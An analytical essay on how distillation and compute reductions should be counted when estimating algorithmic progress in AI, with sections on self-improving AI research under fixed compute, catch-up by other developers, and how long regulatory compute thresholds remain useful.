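Multiplying yearly rates of algorithmic progress together can be misleading, a commenter argued in an online exchange, because most algorithmic improvements help only the models and tasks of their time, while cheaper chips help with everything that comes later. The commenter gave the example of a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Its total fruit harvest has not grown a thousandfold.

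Another commenter replied that transformers, the Chinchilla rule and reinforcement learning for reasoning all still help at larger scales. The first commenter accepted that some gains last, but estimated the lasting gains for ordinary transformers at about fivefold over six years, or 1.3-fold a year. That figure comes from training old and new designs on the same text, so it excludes better data, mixture-of-experts models and post-training. The first commenter also gave an example from OLMo 2, where an apparent twofold saving in compute disappeared once the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

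Compute reductions from successive student models are especially easy to combine wrongly. Suppose that for three years in a row, a new student matches the previous year's flagship with a tenth of its compute. Each student matched a different flagship, so no single capability has come to need a thousand times less compute. Trends that hold one score fixed, as MIRI's do, avoid this mistake within each score level, but they don't justify multiplying the reductions at one level by those at another.

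The experiments with stronger teachers are also evidence against steady compounding. For Lu and Liu's 1.7-billion-parameter student, the benchmark gain from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 4.3 percent when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and fell to 2.8 percent at 300 billion. The gain on unfamiliar text peaked later, then also fell. The Apple experiments indicated that students also lose their advantage over ordinary models after enough training.

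Gains could still accumulate if each flagship helped to train the next, larger one. The 8-billion-parameter student that learned from a smaller teacher is some evidence that this can work. But that run used only $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the benefit shrank as the size gap between teacher and student widened. With a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, the same student improved by only 1.4 percent on unfamiliar text and got slightly worse on benchmarks. Distillation between generations probably helps at the frontier, but far less than it helps small students.

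### Which measure for which purpose?

The right way to count distillation depends on the decision that the number is meant to inform.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Teacher's compute | Overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI research at fixed compute | Frontier progress | Count everything that comes out of the fixed budget | Correct for the training penalty |
| Predicting when others match a capability | Catch-up progress, with and without access to a teacher | Count the logits or synthetic text but not the training of an available teacher | Leave in |
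| Judging how long a legal threshold works | Catch-up progress in the compute the law counts | Follow the law | Leave in |
| Comparing the cost of products | Lifetime compute or money | Add a share of the teacher's training | Count both training and use |

#### AI research that speeds itself up

Some forecasters think AI systems could soon do AI research well enough to improve themselves rapidly without more computer chips. Forethought frames the question as whether better algorithms could produce a takeoff while total compute stays constant. A common model asks how much efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency grows by a factor of $a$ while cumulative effort grows by a factor of $e$, the returns to research are

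$$r = \frac{\ln a}{\ln e}.$$

Above 1, progress feeds on itself and accelerates. Below 1, it fizzles out.

Suppose efficiency grows tenfold while cumulative effort grows fivefold, so $r$ is about 1.4. Suppose also that half of the efficiency growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from better teachers that companies trained with ever more compute. With compute fixed, that half would stop, so efficiency would grow only 3.2-fold and $r$ would be about 0.7. In this invented case, whether the model predicts an explosion depends on how it treats distillation.

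Ho raises a similar problem in his essay for Epoch AI, about improvements that help only in large training runs. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach's team attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to such improvements. Ho notes that earlier estimates of $r$ assumed 3-fold progress a year. He says his own guess of 10-fold would raise those estimates several-fold, but by the formula above it would only about double them. On balance, he now considers a software-driven explosion less likely than before, though still possible.

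Better data could be a way around the limit. Automated researchers could try many data filters or build better reinforcement learning tasks, using small experiments to find out what works. Distillation would also help, because a student model that needs a fifth of the compute to run would allow five times as many automated researchers on the same chips. But repeating that gain would require a better teacher or a better training recipe, and developing either would use some of the fixed compute budget.

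#### Matching the frontier

Forecasts of how a capability will spread should include distilled models, even though a student's skill depends on someone else's compute. If a company can train a model that helps with cyberattacks using a thousandth of the compute the first such model needed, the danger is the same whether or not the model was distilled.

They should also state what access they assume. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation authorised when it takes place within one company or when an open model's licence permits it. Someone who copies a closed model's answers against its owner's wishes may get a weaker training signal, and the owner can try to stop the copying. A published rate of catch-up therefore depends on which models people could learn from at the time, as well as on their methods. If the leading companies stopped releasing open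 models and blocked copying, catch-up would slow even though researchers still knew the same methods.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether developers with little compute can use it efficiently enough to compete with, or even overtake, those with more. Distillation makes catching up much more plausible than overtaking. It saves the most compute when the teacher is already better than the student, and the teacher's owner can use the same methods.

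#### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold acts as a trigger for closer scrutiny, in the words of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* a "regulatory trigger", but it has a limited life for any particular capability. If the first model with that capability took $F$ times the threshold, and the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then later models can have it without crossing the threshold after

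$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

Take a capability that first appears at $10^{26}$ FLOP under a threshold of $10^{25}$, so that $F = 10$.

| Yearly fall in the compute the law counts | Time until models with the capability can stay below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The faster estimates of algorithmic progress include distilled models, while the slowest mostly excludes them. For a law whose compute threshold doesn't count the teacher's compute, the estimates that include distilled models are the relevant ones, however uncertain they are. A regulator who relied on a pre-training estimate would expect the threshold to last two or three times as long as it actually would. Counting the teacher's compute would make the threshold last longer on paper, but the law would then also cover weak models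 distilled from large ones.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation among the reasons training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Overtraining also weakens the link, since it can push a small model over a compute threshold without making it as capable as a larger model trained with the same compute. Thresholds remain more useful for spotting the first model with a new capability, which usually requires a very large training run, than for tracking the cheaper models that follow. For those, regulators need to test what the models can do.
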